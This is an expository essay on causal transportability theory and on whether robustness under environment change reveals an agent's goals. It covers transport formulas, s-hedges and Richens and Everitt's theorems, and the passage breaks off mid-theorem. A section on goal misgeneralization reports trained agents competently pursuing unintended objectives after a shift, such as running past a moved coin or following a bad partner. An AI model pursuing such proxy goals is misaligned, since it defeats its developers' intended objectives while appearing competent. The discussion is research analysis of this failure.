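# What causal transportability theory implies for how learned goals generalize

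## Causal models, changed environments and learned goals

Transportability theory is the branch of causal inference that works out when knowledge gained in one environment holds in another whose causes partly differ. A doctor faces this problem when reading about a drug trial in another country, as does an engineer who trains a robot in simulation and then sends it outdoors. Since 2024, researchers have also reasoned in the opposite direction, from how well an agent generalizes to what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

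Do such results also extend to goals? If a system keeps performing well when its environment changes, does that show what it is trying to achieve? This matters to developers of AI systems, who reward a system in one set of environments, see it do well, and then deploy it in environments that differ from all of them. If good performance under change guaranteed that the system pursued the objective they had rewarded, developers could test its goals by testing its competence. To find out whether it does, we need to define precisely what counts as a change in the environment and what counts as doing well in the changed environment.

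### Seeing and doing

A causal model consists of a graph, whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and of the probabilities or functions attached to each variable. From the two together one can compute the effect of any outside change. When the attached quantities are probabilities, the model is a causal Bayesian network. Its graph has no cycles, and its joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it):

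P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

This factorization alone does not make a network causal. Pearl (2019), in a section written for Stuart Russell's chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives an example with two variables, Fire and Smoke. An arrow from Fire to Smoke can represent the same joint distribution as an arrow from Smoke to Fire, because Bayes' rule converts one set of probabilities into the other. A causal graph must also represent the effects of interventions correctly. Here the arrow has to run from Fire to Smoke, because putting out a fire stops the smoke but clearing the smoke does not stop the fire.

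An example with invented numbers shows the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. Suppose a fire burns in a building with probability 0.1, and smoke appears with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.01 if there is none. Fire and smoke occur together with probability 0.09, and smoke occurs with probability 0.099 overall, so by Bayes' rule the probability of fire for someone who sees smoke is about 0.91. If a technician instead switches on a smoke machine, smoke is certain but the probability of fire is still 0.1. The technician's act is written do(Smoke = 1). An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, so its value is no longer evidence about them.

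The general rule is the truncated factorization. To find the distribution after do(X = x), where X may be one variable or several, delete the factors that belong to X and leave the others as they were:

If v agrees with X = x, then P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where the product is over all Vᵢ not in X. Otherwise, P(v | do(x)) = 0.

For the smoke machine, deleting P(Smoke | Fire) leaves only P(Fire), which gives the 0.1. Leaving the other factors unchanged relies on an empirical assumption, that the process which sets one variable stays the same when something interferes with the others. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl call this assumption modularity in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, and prove that, combined with the usual independence conditions of a Bayesian network, it is equivalent to the truncated factorization. A modeller can therefore judge a graph one variable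 and its parents at a time, and in principle test each judgement by controlled experiment.

A structural causal model replaces each conditional probability with an equation. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, every variable has an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where the function fᵢ is deterministic and all the randomness sits in the noise terms Uᵢ, which are independent of one another. Intervening on Smoke now means striking out its equation and writing a constant instead. The extra detail makes it possible to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient would have had heart failure after taking up exercise a year earlier. To answer, one holds that patient's noise terms at values that fit what actually happened, and a causal Bayesian network has no noise terms to hold. For the effects of interventions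 alone, the network is enough.

### A changed environment as an intervention

A hard intervention fixes a variable to a constant. A soft intervention changes the variable's conditional distribution, and may also change which variables are its parents, as long as this creates no cycle. Furnishing the building with materials that smoulder, so that any given fire makes more smoke, would be a soft intervention on Smoke.

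Richens and Everitt work mostly with a narrower class, local interventions. A local intervention applies a function f to the value the variable would have taken, and f doesn't depend on any other variable. Formally, P(vᵢ | paᵢ; σ) is the sum of P(vᵢ′ | paᵢ) over all values vᵢ′ that f maps to vᵢ, where σ is the intervention. A constant f gives a hard intervention, and f(v) = v + k gives a translation, such as moving an object in a game a few steps to the side. They also allow mixtures, which apply one local intervention with probability p₁, another with probability p₂ and so on. For example, adding random noise to a quantity is a mixture of translations.

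The restriction to local interventions is useful because they can be defined without knowing the graph. Describing soft interventions in general requires knowing the graph, since an intervention cannot, for example, make Y depend on X if X already depends on Y. A proof about whether an agent has learned the graph can therefore use local interventions without assuming its conclusion.

Schölkopf and colleagues treat any real-world distribution as a product of causal mechanisms. If a new environment changes the distribution, at least one mechanism must have changed, so the change of environment counts as an intervention. Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries have stations at different altitudes, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ. But the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should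 be nearly the same in both, because the physics is the same. Moving from one country to the other therefore amounts to a soft intervention on altitude. If the data were instead factored into temperature and altitude given temperature, both factors would differ between the countries, and neither could be reused.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. Describing shifts as interventions is useful largely because of this hypothesis. Richens and Everitt observe that mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over a given set of variables, so calling a shift an intervention is not very informative unless one can also name the few mechanisms it changed.

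Some shifts, such as selection bias, still fit this framework badly. Hospital records cover only people ill enough to come in, so their frequencies differ from the population's even though no disease mechanism has changed. Modelling this requires adding a node for hospital admission and conditioning on it. The framework also fits badly when the set of variables changes, as when the new environment contains a kind of object, or offers a kind of action, for which the old model had no node. This is probably the more serious gap for forecasts about AI systems, since deployment regularly brings things that no one represented in training.

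### Decisions, utility and regret

A causal influence diagram, as defined in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), adds an agent to a causal model by dividing the nodes into three kinds. Chance nodes describe the environment, a decision node represents the agent's choice, and a utility node holds the agent's score. Arrows into the decision node, called information links, show what the agent can observe when it chooses.

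An automatic alarm in the building can be modeled with Fire and Smoke as chance nodes and a decision D to ring or stay silent. An information link runs from Smoke to D because the alarm's only sensor detects smoke. The utility U depends on D and Fire. It is 1 if the alarm rings when there is a fire or stays silent when there is none, and 0 otherwise. The diagram does not specify probabilities for D. A policy π(d | pa_D) supplies them, turning the diagram into an ordinary causal model in which one can compute the expected utility E^π[U].

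With the numbers above, the best policy is to ring on smoke and only on smoke, which gives the right result with probability 0.981. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available in the same environment:

δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U]

where π* is an optimal policy. Ringing on smoke has a regret of zero in the ordinary building. Under do(Smoke = 1), however, the same policy rings all day and is right only when a fire happens to be burning, for an expected utility of 0.1. Permanent silence would earn 0.9. The regret of the old policy has gone from 0 to 0.8 though the policy has not changed at all.

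A model with a single decision can still describe a robot or a game-playing program that acts thousands of times. Richens and Everitt point out that the decision can be the choice of a whole policy, and the utility can be the total reward over time.

An agent that copes with change will need different policies in different environments. A policy oracle represents this formally as a map from each intervention σ to the policy π_σ the agent would follow under it. For a good alarm system, the oracle maps "no change" to "ring on smoke" and "smoke machine running" to "stay silent". An oracle is δ-optimal if its regret is at most δ under every intervention in the stated set. The definition does not specify how the agent arrives at each policy, which could be through further training, a little new data or reasoning on the spot.

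The definition assumes the agent is told what has changed, which real systems seldom are. This doesn't weaken proofs about what an agent must know, because adapting to a change one must first detect is at least as hard as adapting to a change one has been told about, and requires at least the same knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from station reports and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its score depends on the real weather, a robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and from how windy the place usually is.

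A jammed gauge and a smoke machine are both examples of domain shift, in which the environment's mechanisms change but the objective doesn't. In a task shift, only the objective changes. If the building's manager decided that the alarm should ring for cigarettes as well as fires, U would change, but fire and smoke would behave as before. A language model given a new kind of task in its prompt faces a task shift, at least in Richens and Everitt's classification.

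### Competence aimed at the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent, after a shift in its environment, competently pursues an objective that matched the training utility only during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Moving the coin was a domain shift, which changed the environment but not the objective, although the agent's behaviour looks as if the objective had changed.

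In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops doing anything sensible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner, steering skilfully around every obstacle, and kept collecting penalties. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while following the bad partner drives the total far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent agent risks accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

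The boundary between goal misgeneralization and capability failure is partly a matter of definition. Shah and colleagues count a failure as one of capability if the system can no longer achieve the intended goal in the new environment. They also attribute goals from behaviour alone, so the system need not contain a representation of a goal or have anything like a desire. Here too, the utility that an agent "pursues" is simply the one its behaviour maximizes.

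A badly specified reward is a different problem, and it is the developers' fault. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommendation system that is rewarded for clicks. Its designers would prefer it not to use polarising posts to make its users' clicks more predictable. If it does so anyway, it is maximizing what they rewarded, and they need a better reward. The agent that ran past the coin had a correct reward in every training level, so rewriting the reward would not have helped.

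Misgeneralization is one way an agent's learned behaviour can carry over to new environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether knowing how developers trained an agent makes it possible to predict how its behaviour will carry over.

### Knowing the environment and pursuing the intended goal

The alarm example shows that knowledge of the environment does not determine how a learned goal generalizes. Suppose a smoke-seeking alarm gets a utility of 1 when it rings for smoke or stays silent without it, regardless of whether there is a fire. In the ordinary building, it follows the same policy as an alarm that pursues the intended goal, and it scores the same 0.981. When the smoke machine is switched on, the smoke-seeking alarm rings, and its regret is 0.8 under the training utility but zero under its own.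 The alarm may have a perfect model of the building, including the fact that machine smoke leaves the probability of fire at 0.1, but that fact does not affect what it does.

Suppose a mistaken alarm has the intended goal but treats machine smoke as a sign of fire. It also rings, with the same regret of 0.8, so an observer who sees only the ringing cannot tell whether an alarm has the wrong goal or the wrong model. Better information about smoke machines would correct the mistaken alarm but would not change the smoke-seeking one.

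In more complicated systems, better information can even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is systematically biased, it can also increase goal misgeneralization, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

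Richens and Everitt proved a version of the knowledge claim, that an agent robust to changes in its environment has learned how that environment works. The goal claim is that such an agent also pursues the intended goal in the changed environments. As Friedl and colleagues note, the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given and fixed, so it does not establish the goal claim.

The definition of regret explains why this matters. Regret is always regret with respect to some utility. If an agent has low regret for the training utility in every changed environment, then it already behaves as its developers intended in all of them, and the theorem derives knowledge from that assumption. It does not derive the goal from the knowledge. Nor does the proof require that the utility be the intended one. An agent robust with respect to some unintended utility would also have to encode the causes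 that matter for that utility, so long as the utility met the theorem's conditions. (The smoke-seeking alarm's does not: copying the sensor is the best policy in every environment, and it calls for no causal knowledge at all.)

Developers can check regret for the training utility only in the environments they test. An agent may pass every check and still pursue something else in other environments, so any claim about its goal there needs a separate argument.

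## When knowledge from one environment holds in another

Suppose one city has run a randomized trial of a treatment, and a second city, which has records of its own patients but has run no trial, wants to know whether to adopt it. Real cities are alike in some ways and different in others, so the trial may be useful to the second city even if its result doesn't carry over unchanged. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) set out transportability theory for such cases in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*.

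Earlier writing on external validity, as the subject was mostly called, consisted largely of warnings about what might go wrong. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists then both at UCLA, wanted conditions under which transferring knowledge from one environment to another would be justified.

### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram records what two environments have in common. It is the causal graph of both, with an extra node S pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it using structural causal models. Let the source environment have functions fᵢ and noise distributions P(Uᵢ), and let the target have fᵢ* and P*(Uᵢ). The diagram contains every arrow of the shared graph, plus an arrow Sᵢ → Vᵢ wherever fᵢ might differ from fᵢ* or P(Uᵢ) from P*(Uᵢ). Setting S to the value s* switches from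 the source to the target:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

Here and below, a star marks the target's probabilities. An S node amounts to an unspecified soft intervention on the variable it points at.

Most of the diagram's assumptions come from the S nodes it omits, since a variable without one is assumed to have the same mechanism in both environments. A cautious modeller can add S nodes freely, but each one may rule out an inference, and if every variable has one, the source experiments are useless. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that judging which mechanisms two populations share takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for either.

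A causal effect is transportable if observational and experimental data from the source, combined with only observational data from the target, uniquely determine the effect in the target for every pair of models that fits the diagram.

### Deriving the transport formula

Let X be the treatment, Y recovery and Z the patient's age. Age affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers, and the treatment can affect recovery, so the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The cities differ only in their age distributions, so a single S node points at Z.

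The rule for reading independences off a graph is called d-separation. Two variables are independent given a set of others if that set blocks every path between them. A variable in the set blocks any path through it unless two arrows on the path point into it. If two arrows on the path do point into a variable, it blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is in the set.

The derivation starts by splitting the target effect by age, which uses only ordinary probability:

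P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

Next, s* drops out of the first factor. This step requires Y to be independent of S given Z in the graph without the arrows into X, which are removed because the experimenter controls X. The condition holds here because conditioning on Z blocks the only remaining path, S → Z → Y. Pearl and Bareinboim call a variable with this property S-admissible.

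Then do(x) drops out of the second factor, because treating people doesn't change their age. In the graph, once the arrows into X are gone, the only path between X and Z is X → Y ← Z, and it is blocked at Y. What remains of the second factor is P(z | s*), which is P*(z) by the definition of S. The result is the transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The trial supplies the first factor and the second city's records supply the other. Both omissions follow from the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do.

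Suppose 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones recover with the treatment, and half of each group recover without it. In the trial city, 30% of patients are old, so treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. In the second city, 80% are old, and the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. Treating everyone is therefore better than treating no one in the trial city, but worse in the second. It is better only when fewer than 75% of patients are old.

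A health board that copied the trial's 68% would overestimate recovery by 20 percentage points, though its regret would be only 0.02. If doctors can see each patient's age, they do best in both cities by treating only the young, and they don't need to know the age distribution. So how much an agent needs to know about a change depends on what it can observe when it acts.

### Why the statistics cannot choose the formula

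Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and that in the trial city all the old patients had the skill and none of the young did. The trial shows 40% recovery among skilled patients and 80% among the rest. A survey finds that 80% of the second city's patients have the skill. If that is because 80% of them are old, reweighting by skill gives the correct figure of 48%. But perhaps only 30% are old, as in the trial city, and most of the young have learned the skill too. Since skill has no effect on recovery, the correct figure would then be 68%. Reweighting by skill would still give 48%, which would lead the city to reject a treatment it should adopt.

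The survey is the same in both cases, but the S node in the diagram points to age in one and to skill in the other. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and skill that can arise when skill is only a proxy for age can also arise when skill has age's causal role. Choosing a formula therefore requires knowing why the populations differ.

The table gives the target's recovery rate under treatment for several positions of S.

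| What differs between the environments | Formula for P*(y \| do(x)) |
|---|---|
| The age distribution | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) P*(z) |
| How language skill depends on age | P(y \| do(x)), unchanged |
| Who chooses to take the treatment | P(y \| do(x)), unchanged |
| How a biomarker between treatment and outcome responds to treatment, with no hidden cause of both treatment and biomarker | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) P*(z \| x) |
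| How the outcome arises, with no hidden cause of both treatment and outcome | P*(y \| x), from target records alone |
| How the outcome arises, with a hidden cause of both treatment and outcome | None |

The biomarker case arises when doctors judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol. The drug changes cholesterol levels, so the weights must be the frequencies of those levels among people who take the drug.

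### When no formula exists

If the second city has a different strain of the disease, the mechanism that produces the outcome differs, and the trial no longer shows what the treatment does there. The city can still learn the effect by comparing its own treated and untreated patients, provided no hidden factor affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers. If there is such a factor, this comparison is misleading too.

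Failing to find a formula doesn't prove that there is none. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, prove it by constructing two models that agree on all the available data and disagree about the target. Treatment X, recovery Y and a hidden trait U each take the value 0 or 1, and half the population has the trait. Left to themselves, people with the trait take the treatment and people without it don't, so X = U. In the source, both models have people recover exactly when X differs from U. They differ only in how recovery works in the target:

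- Model 1: people recover exactly when X = U.
- Model 2: everyone recovers.

In the source city, people who choose for themselves always choose wrongly, so nobody recovers outside the trial, while half recover inside it. In both models, everyone in the target city who chooses for themselves recovers. Neither more records from either city nor more trials in the source city would distinguish the models. But if the target city treats everyone, half recover in model 1 and all recover in model 2. Any formula based on the data would give the same number for both models, so no formula can be correct in both.

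### What the completeness results guarantee

The 2011 paper had already shown that an effect is transportable if the do-calculus can rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without a do. Source experiments supply the terms with a do, and target records supply the terms with an S. But this criterion doesn't include a method for finding the right sequence of steps, or a rule for when to stop looking. The paper's search procedure missed some transportable effects.

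Bareinboim and Pearl's 2012 algorithm, sID, always reaches a verdict. It divides the effect into factors, one for each cluster of variables that hidden common causes tie together. For each factor it checks whether the source experiments can supply it unchanged, and also whether the target's observations alone can determine it. If every factor passes one of these tests, the algorithm assembles them into a formula. The formulas can be intricate. One of their diagrams yields

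P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

which takes two factors from source experiments and two from target records.

If a factor fails both tests, the algorithm returns the part of the diagram responsible, called an s-hedge. Roughly, this is a cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes that includes the treatment, leads to the outcome and has an S node pointing into it. The S node need not point at the outcome, so a changed mechanism several steps upstream can block transport. Wherever there is an s-hedge, one can construct two models like the pair above. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) show in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it. They also prove that the do-calculus is complete for this task, meaning that if it cannot derive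 a transport formula, none exists.

When the algorithm fails, more data of the same kinds will not help, as Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, emphasize. Data from further environments might. They report cases in which several sources together determine an effect that no smaller selection of them does. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Causal Transportability*, give a small example for prediction, in which a label Y has to be predicted from two features:

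P*(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ P¹(x₂ | y, x₁) · P²(y | x₁)

One source supplies the mechanism behind x₂ and the other supplies the label's dependence on x₁.

All these conclusions depend on the diagram. If the modeller omits an S node that belongs there, the algorithm may return a formula that is wrong for the actual target, with no warning.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem implies that, in general, a learner without a causal diagram cannot work out the effects of interventions from observation, however much it observes. The hierarchy has three layers of questions: what one can expect to see, what would happen if one intervened, and what would have happened had things gone differently. For a given model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. By the theorem, this almost never happens,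 so information from one layer almost always leaves some questions at higher layers unanswered.

Suppose a city's records show that all treated patients recover and no untreated ones do. The treatment may be a perfect cure, or it may do nothing, and a hidden trait may lead the same people both to take it and to recover. The records are identical in the two cases, but treating everyone would cure the whole city only in the first.

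"Almost always" here means that the models in which any layer collapses occupy zero volume in a space of probabilities, just as a line has no area on a sheet of paper. Each point in that space represents all the models that imply the same answers to every question at all three layers. One exception is a model in which Y always copies X, even when an experimenter sets X, so observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual question about the two. Such exceptions need not be rare in practice, since engineers build deterministic mechanisms on purpose.

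Answering a question about interventions requires either data from interventions or assumptions about causes, a point the philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized as "no causes in, no causes out". A selection diagram is one way to supply those assumptions.

### Bounds where there is no formula

Even without a formula, the data may limit the possible results in the target. In the two-model example, half of the people in the target choose the treatment, and all of them recover. They would still recover if everyone were treated, so the recovery rate under universal treatment must be between 50% and 100%. The two models give the lowest and highest rates in that range.

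*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) develops this idea into a general method for predictors. The aim is to find a predictor's risk, meaning its expected loss, in a target environment from which there are no data. When the source data and the diagram don't determine the risk, the method computes the largest value compatible with both.

The calculation has to cover every model that fits, however complicated its hidden variables. This is manageable because hidden variables matter only through the function they select. If a binary feature X influences a binary label Y, there are four possible functions: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. A model then reduces to a list of probabilities over such functions. These probabilities must reproduce the source data and match across environments wherever the diagram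 has no S node. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the maximum risk over these reduced models is a tight upper bound, meaning that the risk cannot exceed it and no smaller bound would be valid.

A classifier can perform well in two environments that each share a mechanism with a third, and still fail in the third. In one of the paper's examples, there is a single feature, x, and the classifier always predicts the opposite of it. It errs about 11% of the time in the first source and 6% in the second. The target shares the label's mechanism with the first source and the feature's mechanism with the second. Calculating from the example's probabilities gives a worst-case error of about 96% in the target. In the first source, about 72% of cases have x = 1 and y = 0, and the data don't show whether the label is 0 because of x or would have been 0 anyway. If it would have been 0 anyway, the classifier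 is usually wrong in the target, where x is usually 0 and the classifier therefore predicts 1.

Another example compares three classifiers. The label depends on ten causes and some noise, which also affects a feature W. A feature Z usually copies the label and otherwise copies W.

| What the classifier uses | Error in the two sources | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% |
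| The causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% and 5% | 4% |

The classifier that does best in the first source fails in the target because the mechanism behind W has changed. Relying only on the label's causes is safe but ignores Z, an effect of the label that predicts well everywhere because its mechanism stays the same. Choosing well among the three therefore depends on knowing which mechanisms change, and a rule such as "use only causes" can't replace that knowledge.

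Once worst cases can be computed, one can choose the predictor whose worst case is least bad. Jalaldoust and colleagues' procedure, Causal Robust Optimization, searches for such a predictor step by step. In the treatment example, suppose a third city's age distribution is unknown. Between 40% and 80% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 50% would recover if no one were, so a city preparing for the worst case would not treat. If a census shows that at most 60% of patients are old, at least 56% would recover with treatment, so the city would treat everyone instead. Preparing for the worst case can reduce recoveries. If only 30% of patients were old, withholding treatment would lower the recovery rate by 18 percentage points.

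The bounds still depend on assumptions about which mechanisms the target shares with the sources. When the causal graph is unknown, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose assuming that any mechanism that stayed stable across all the sources will stay stable in the target. This assumption is more plausible when the sources are many and varied, but source data alone cannot confirm it.

### Bandits, whole models and pretrained networks

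The two models in the no-formula proof give different results only for an experiment in the target. An agent that can act there can run the experiment, but it will make some bad choices in the process. The standard setting for this trade-off is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, give such an agent data from other environments and a selection diagram. From these, the agent can calculate the expected rewards of some actions and bounds on the expected rewards of others. If one action's expected reward is at most 0.4 and another's is at least 0.5, the agent never needs to try the first.

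Park and Lee prove that their algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ordinary bandit algorithms can achieve this too, but Park and Lee's bound depends explicitly on how informative the earlier data are. In their experiments, the algorithm could also outperform agents that learned only in the target environment.

Classical transportability theory handles one effect at a time. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) instead look for a single map that turns the source's behaviour under every intervention of interest into the target's. They characterize when such a map exists. If it does, all the effects transport at once. But several effects may each have a transport formula even when no single map accounts for them all, and they call this the compatibility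 gap.

If there is no exact map, researchers can learn an approximate one and convert its error into an interval for each effect. This works both when an effect has no formula and when it has one but there are no target data to put into it. The intervals are valid for targets within a chosen distance of the source, so the user has to judge how large a shift to allow for. On synthetic data and a real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value once the chosen distance was large enough to cover the actual shift, though some were too wide to be informative. Stating the direction of the expected shift in advance made the intervals several times narrower.

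Much of this work assumes a short list of named variables, which images and text don't provide. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, start instead from the internal representation of a pretrained network. Their running example is a panel whose members answer moral questions. To predict the answer y to a question x, one can infer what sort of person u probably responded and then what such a person would say:

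P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u)

A different panel attracts different people, so P(u | x) changes, but P(y | x, u) stays the same because the same sort of person gives the same answer to the same question. The source data show only the sum, not the two distributions behind it. They still limit what the best prediction in the target could be, because the two distributions must produce that sum.

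To use this, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that simple linear readouts of the network's representation capture both parts. An adversary then alters the representation to change which sort of person seems to be answering, without changing how each sort answers, and a learner trains against the worst alterations. They prove that, with ideal optimization, the learner finds the predictor with the best possible worst-case performance.

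They tested the method on Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose colour correlates positively with the label in training and negatively in the test. Their method reached 76% accuracy, while six established methods fell to around 10%, about the accuracy of predicting from colour alone. The benchmark flips a quarter of its labels at random, so a predictor that uses only shape should score about 75%. On two benchmarks of ordinary images, where the assumption of a stable label mechanism holds only approximately, the method was competitive with the others but had no comparable lead.

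The classical theory also assumes that data points are independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas production lines and acting agents generate sequences. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, replace that assumption with explicit statements of which mechanisms repeat, and where. They recover the standard transport results and can also handle questions such as how a three-step manufacturing process will perform after one step is swapped for a version that engineers have tested only separately. It is still a conjecture that their method finds every answer the classical algorithms find for transport problems.

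### Assumptions that are not in the diagram

The impossibility proofs concern what follows from the data and the diagram alone. As Pearl and Bareinboim note, further assumptions such as linearity or monotonicity can settle questions that the data and diagram leave open. Suppose the doctors in the two-model example know that in their city the treatment never prevents a recovery, which a selection diagram cannot express. This rules out model 1, in which people without the trait recover if left alone but not if treated. Every untreated person in the target's records recovered, so they would all have recovered with treatment too, and the answer is 100%.

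Richens and Everitt point out that transportability theory shows causal knowledge to be necessary for generalization only if all of the learner's prior assumptions are causal. Neural networks have other inductive biases, meaning that their architecture and training make them tend to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A bias towards smooth or simple functions might be enough for low regret in many new environments without any causal knowledge. To show that robust agents must have causal knowledge whatever their biases, Richens and Everitt therefore reason from how well the agent performs and assume nothing about how it learned.

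## Proofs that an agent robust to change encodes a causal model

Richens and Everitt's proof is a procedure for questioning an agent. The questioner specifies many different changes to the environment and notes which policy the agent would follow after each one. At certain points, a slight adjustment to the change makes the agent switch decisions. The questioner can calculate the environment's causal graph and its probabilities from these switch points. The questioner starts out knowing only which variables exist and how the agent is scored. The rest of the information comes from the agent's policies, so the agent must already have had it, whatever its architecture or training.

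### How a choice can reveal a cause

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1. An agent chooses D, also 0 or 1, without seeing either variable, and scores 1 if D = Y and 0 otherwise. Ordinarily, P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.3. These probabilities fit X causing Y and Y causing X equally well, so observation alone can't determine which causes the other.

The questioner now describes a mixture of two interventions to the agent: do(X = 1) with probability q, and do(Y = 0) otherwise. When q is small, Y is almost certainly 0 and the agent should choose 0. What happens as q grows depends on the direction of causation:

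- If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9. Across the whole mixture Y = 1 has probability 0.9q, which passes one half at q = 5/9.
- If Y causes X, setting X does nothing to Y, which keeps its ordinary probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Across the mixture Y = 1 has probability 0.6q, which passes one half at q = 5/6.

An optimal agent switches D from 0 to 1 exactly when Y = 1 becomes more likely than Y = 0. If it switches at q = 5/9, X causes Y, and if it switches at q = 5/6, Y causes X. The questioner learns this by watching D, without observing X or Y. More generally, if p is the probability of Y = 1 after do(X = 1), the agent switches at q = 1/(2p), so the questioner can calculate p = 1/(2q).

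A questioner who doesn't know the ordinary probabilities can ask about do(X = 0) as well. If p differs between do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), then X influences Y. (A hidden common cause of X and Y is not a third possibility here, because the theorems assume that the list of variables includes every common cause.)

### What the task must be like

The theorems apply to unmediated tasks, in which the decision affects the score directly and not through the environment. A fire alarm's task is unmediated if the fire burns the same way whether or not the alarm rings, and mediated if the ringing brings someone who puts the fire out. Classification and regression are usually unmediated, since predicting a label seldom changes the thing being labeled. Most control and reinforcement learning tasks are mediated.

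The task must also have domain dependence, meaning that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. Otherwise an agent could adapt perfectly without ever changing its policy, as the smoke-seeking alarm does by copying its sensor. Together, the two assumptions imply that no single decision is best in every state of the environment. The questioner can therefore always find an intervention that makes a different decision best, and mix it in to force a switch. In the example, that intervention was do(Y = 0).

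The utility stays fixed throughout, and the questioner knows what it is. This matters because a switch point depends on the agent's utility as well as its expectations. Suppose an agent scores 2 points instead of one for correctly choosing 1. It switches once 2pq exceeds 1 − pq, at q = 1/(3p). If Y causes X, then p = 0.6 and it switches at 5/9, which is also where the original agent switches if X causes Y. A questioner who mistook this agent's utility for the original one would therefore conclude that X causes Y when Y causes X.

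Further questions could expose that mistake. Given do(Y = 1) with probability q and do(Y = 0) otherwise, the original agent switches at q = 1/2 and the other at q = 1/3. But Richens and Everitt's procedure takes the utility as an input and does not check it, so other proofs must address the case where the agent pursues a different utility from the one used in training.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 shows that, for almost all tasks that satisfy the two assumptions, an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility. A variable is upstream if a chain of arrows leads from it to the utility node. The interventions include some that hide part of what the agent would normally observe.

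As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions to "almost all" have zero volume. The proof fails only where the environment's conditional probabilities and the values of the utility function exactly satisfy some polynomial equation. Richens and Everitt give a counterexample with the graph X → Y → U. Y is normally distributed with mean zero, X affects only its variance, and U = D + Y. Changing X changes the variance of U but not its mean, so the optimal policy stays the same and nothing about X can be learned from it.

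In this example the best decision doesn't depend on Y either, because Y adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent does. A variable that enters the score this way doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the alarm's owner also added a bonus to its score whenever the tenants paid their rent, an optimal alarm wouldn't need to model rent payments. Mathematically, such cases have zero volume, but they may be common in practice because people who design rewards often add separate terms together.

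Theorem 2 extends the result to agents whose regret is at most δ under every intervention in the set. The questioner then recovers an approximate model, whose conditional probabilities satisfy

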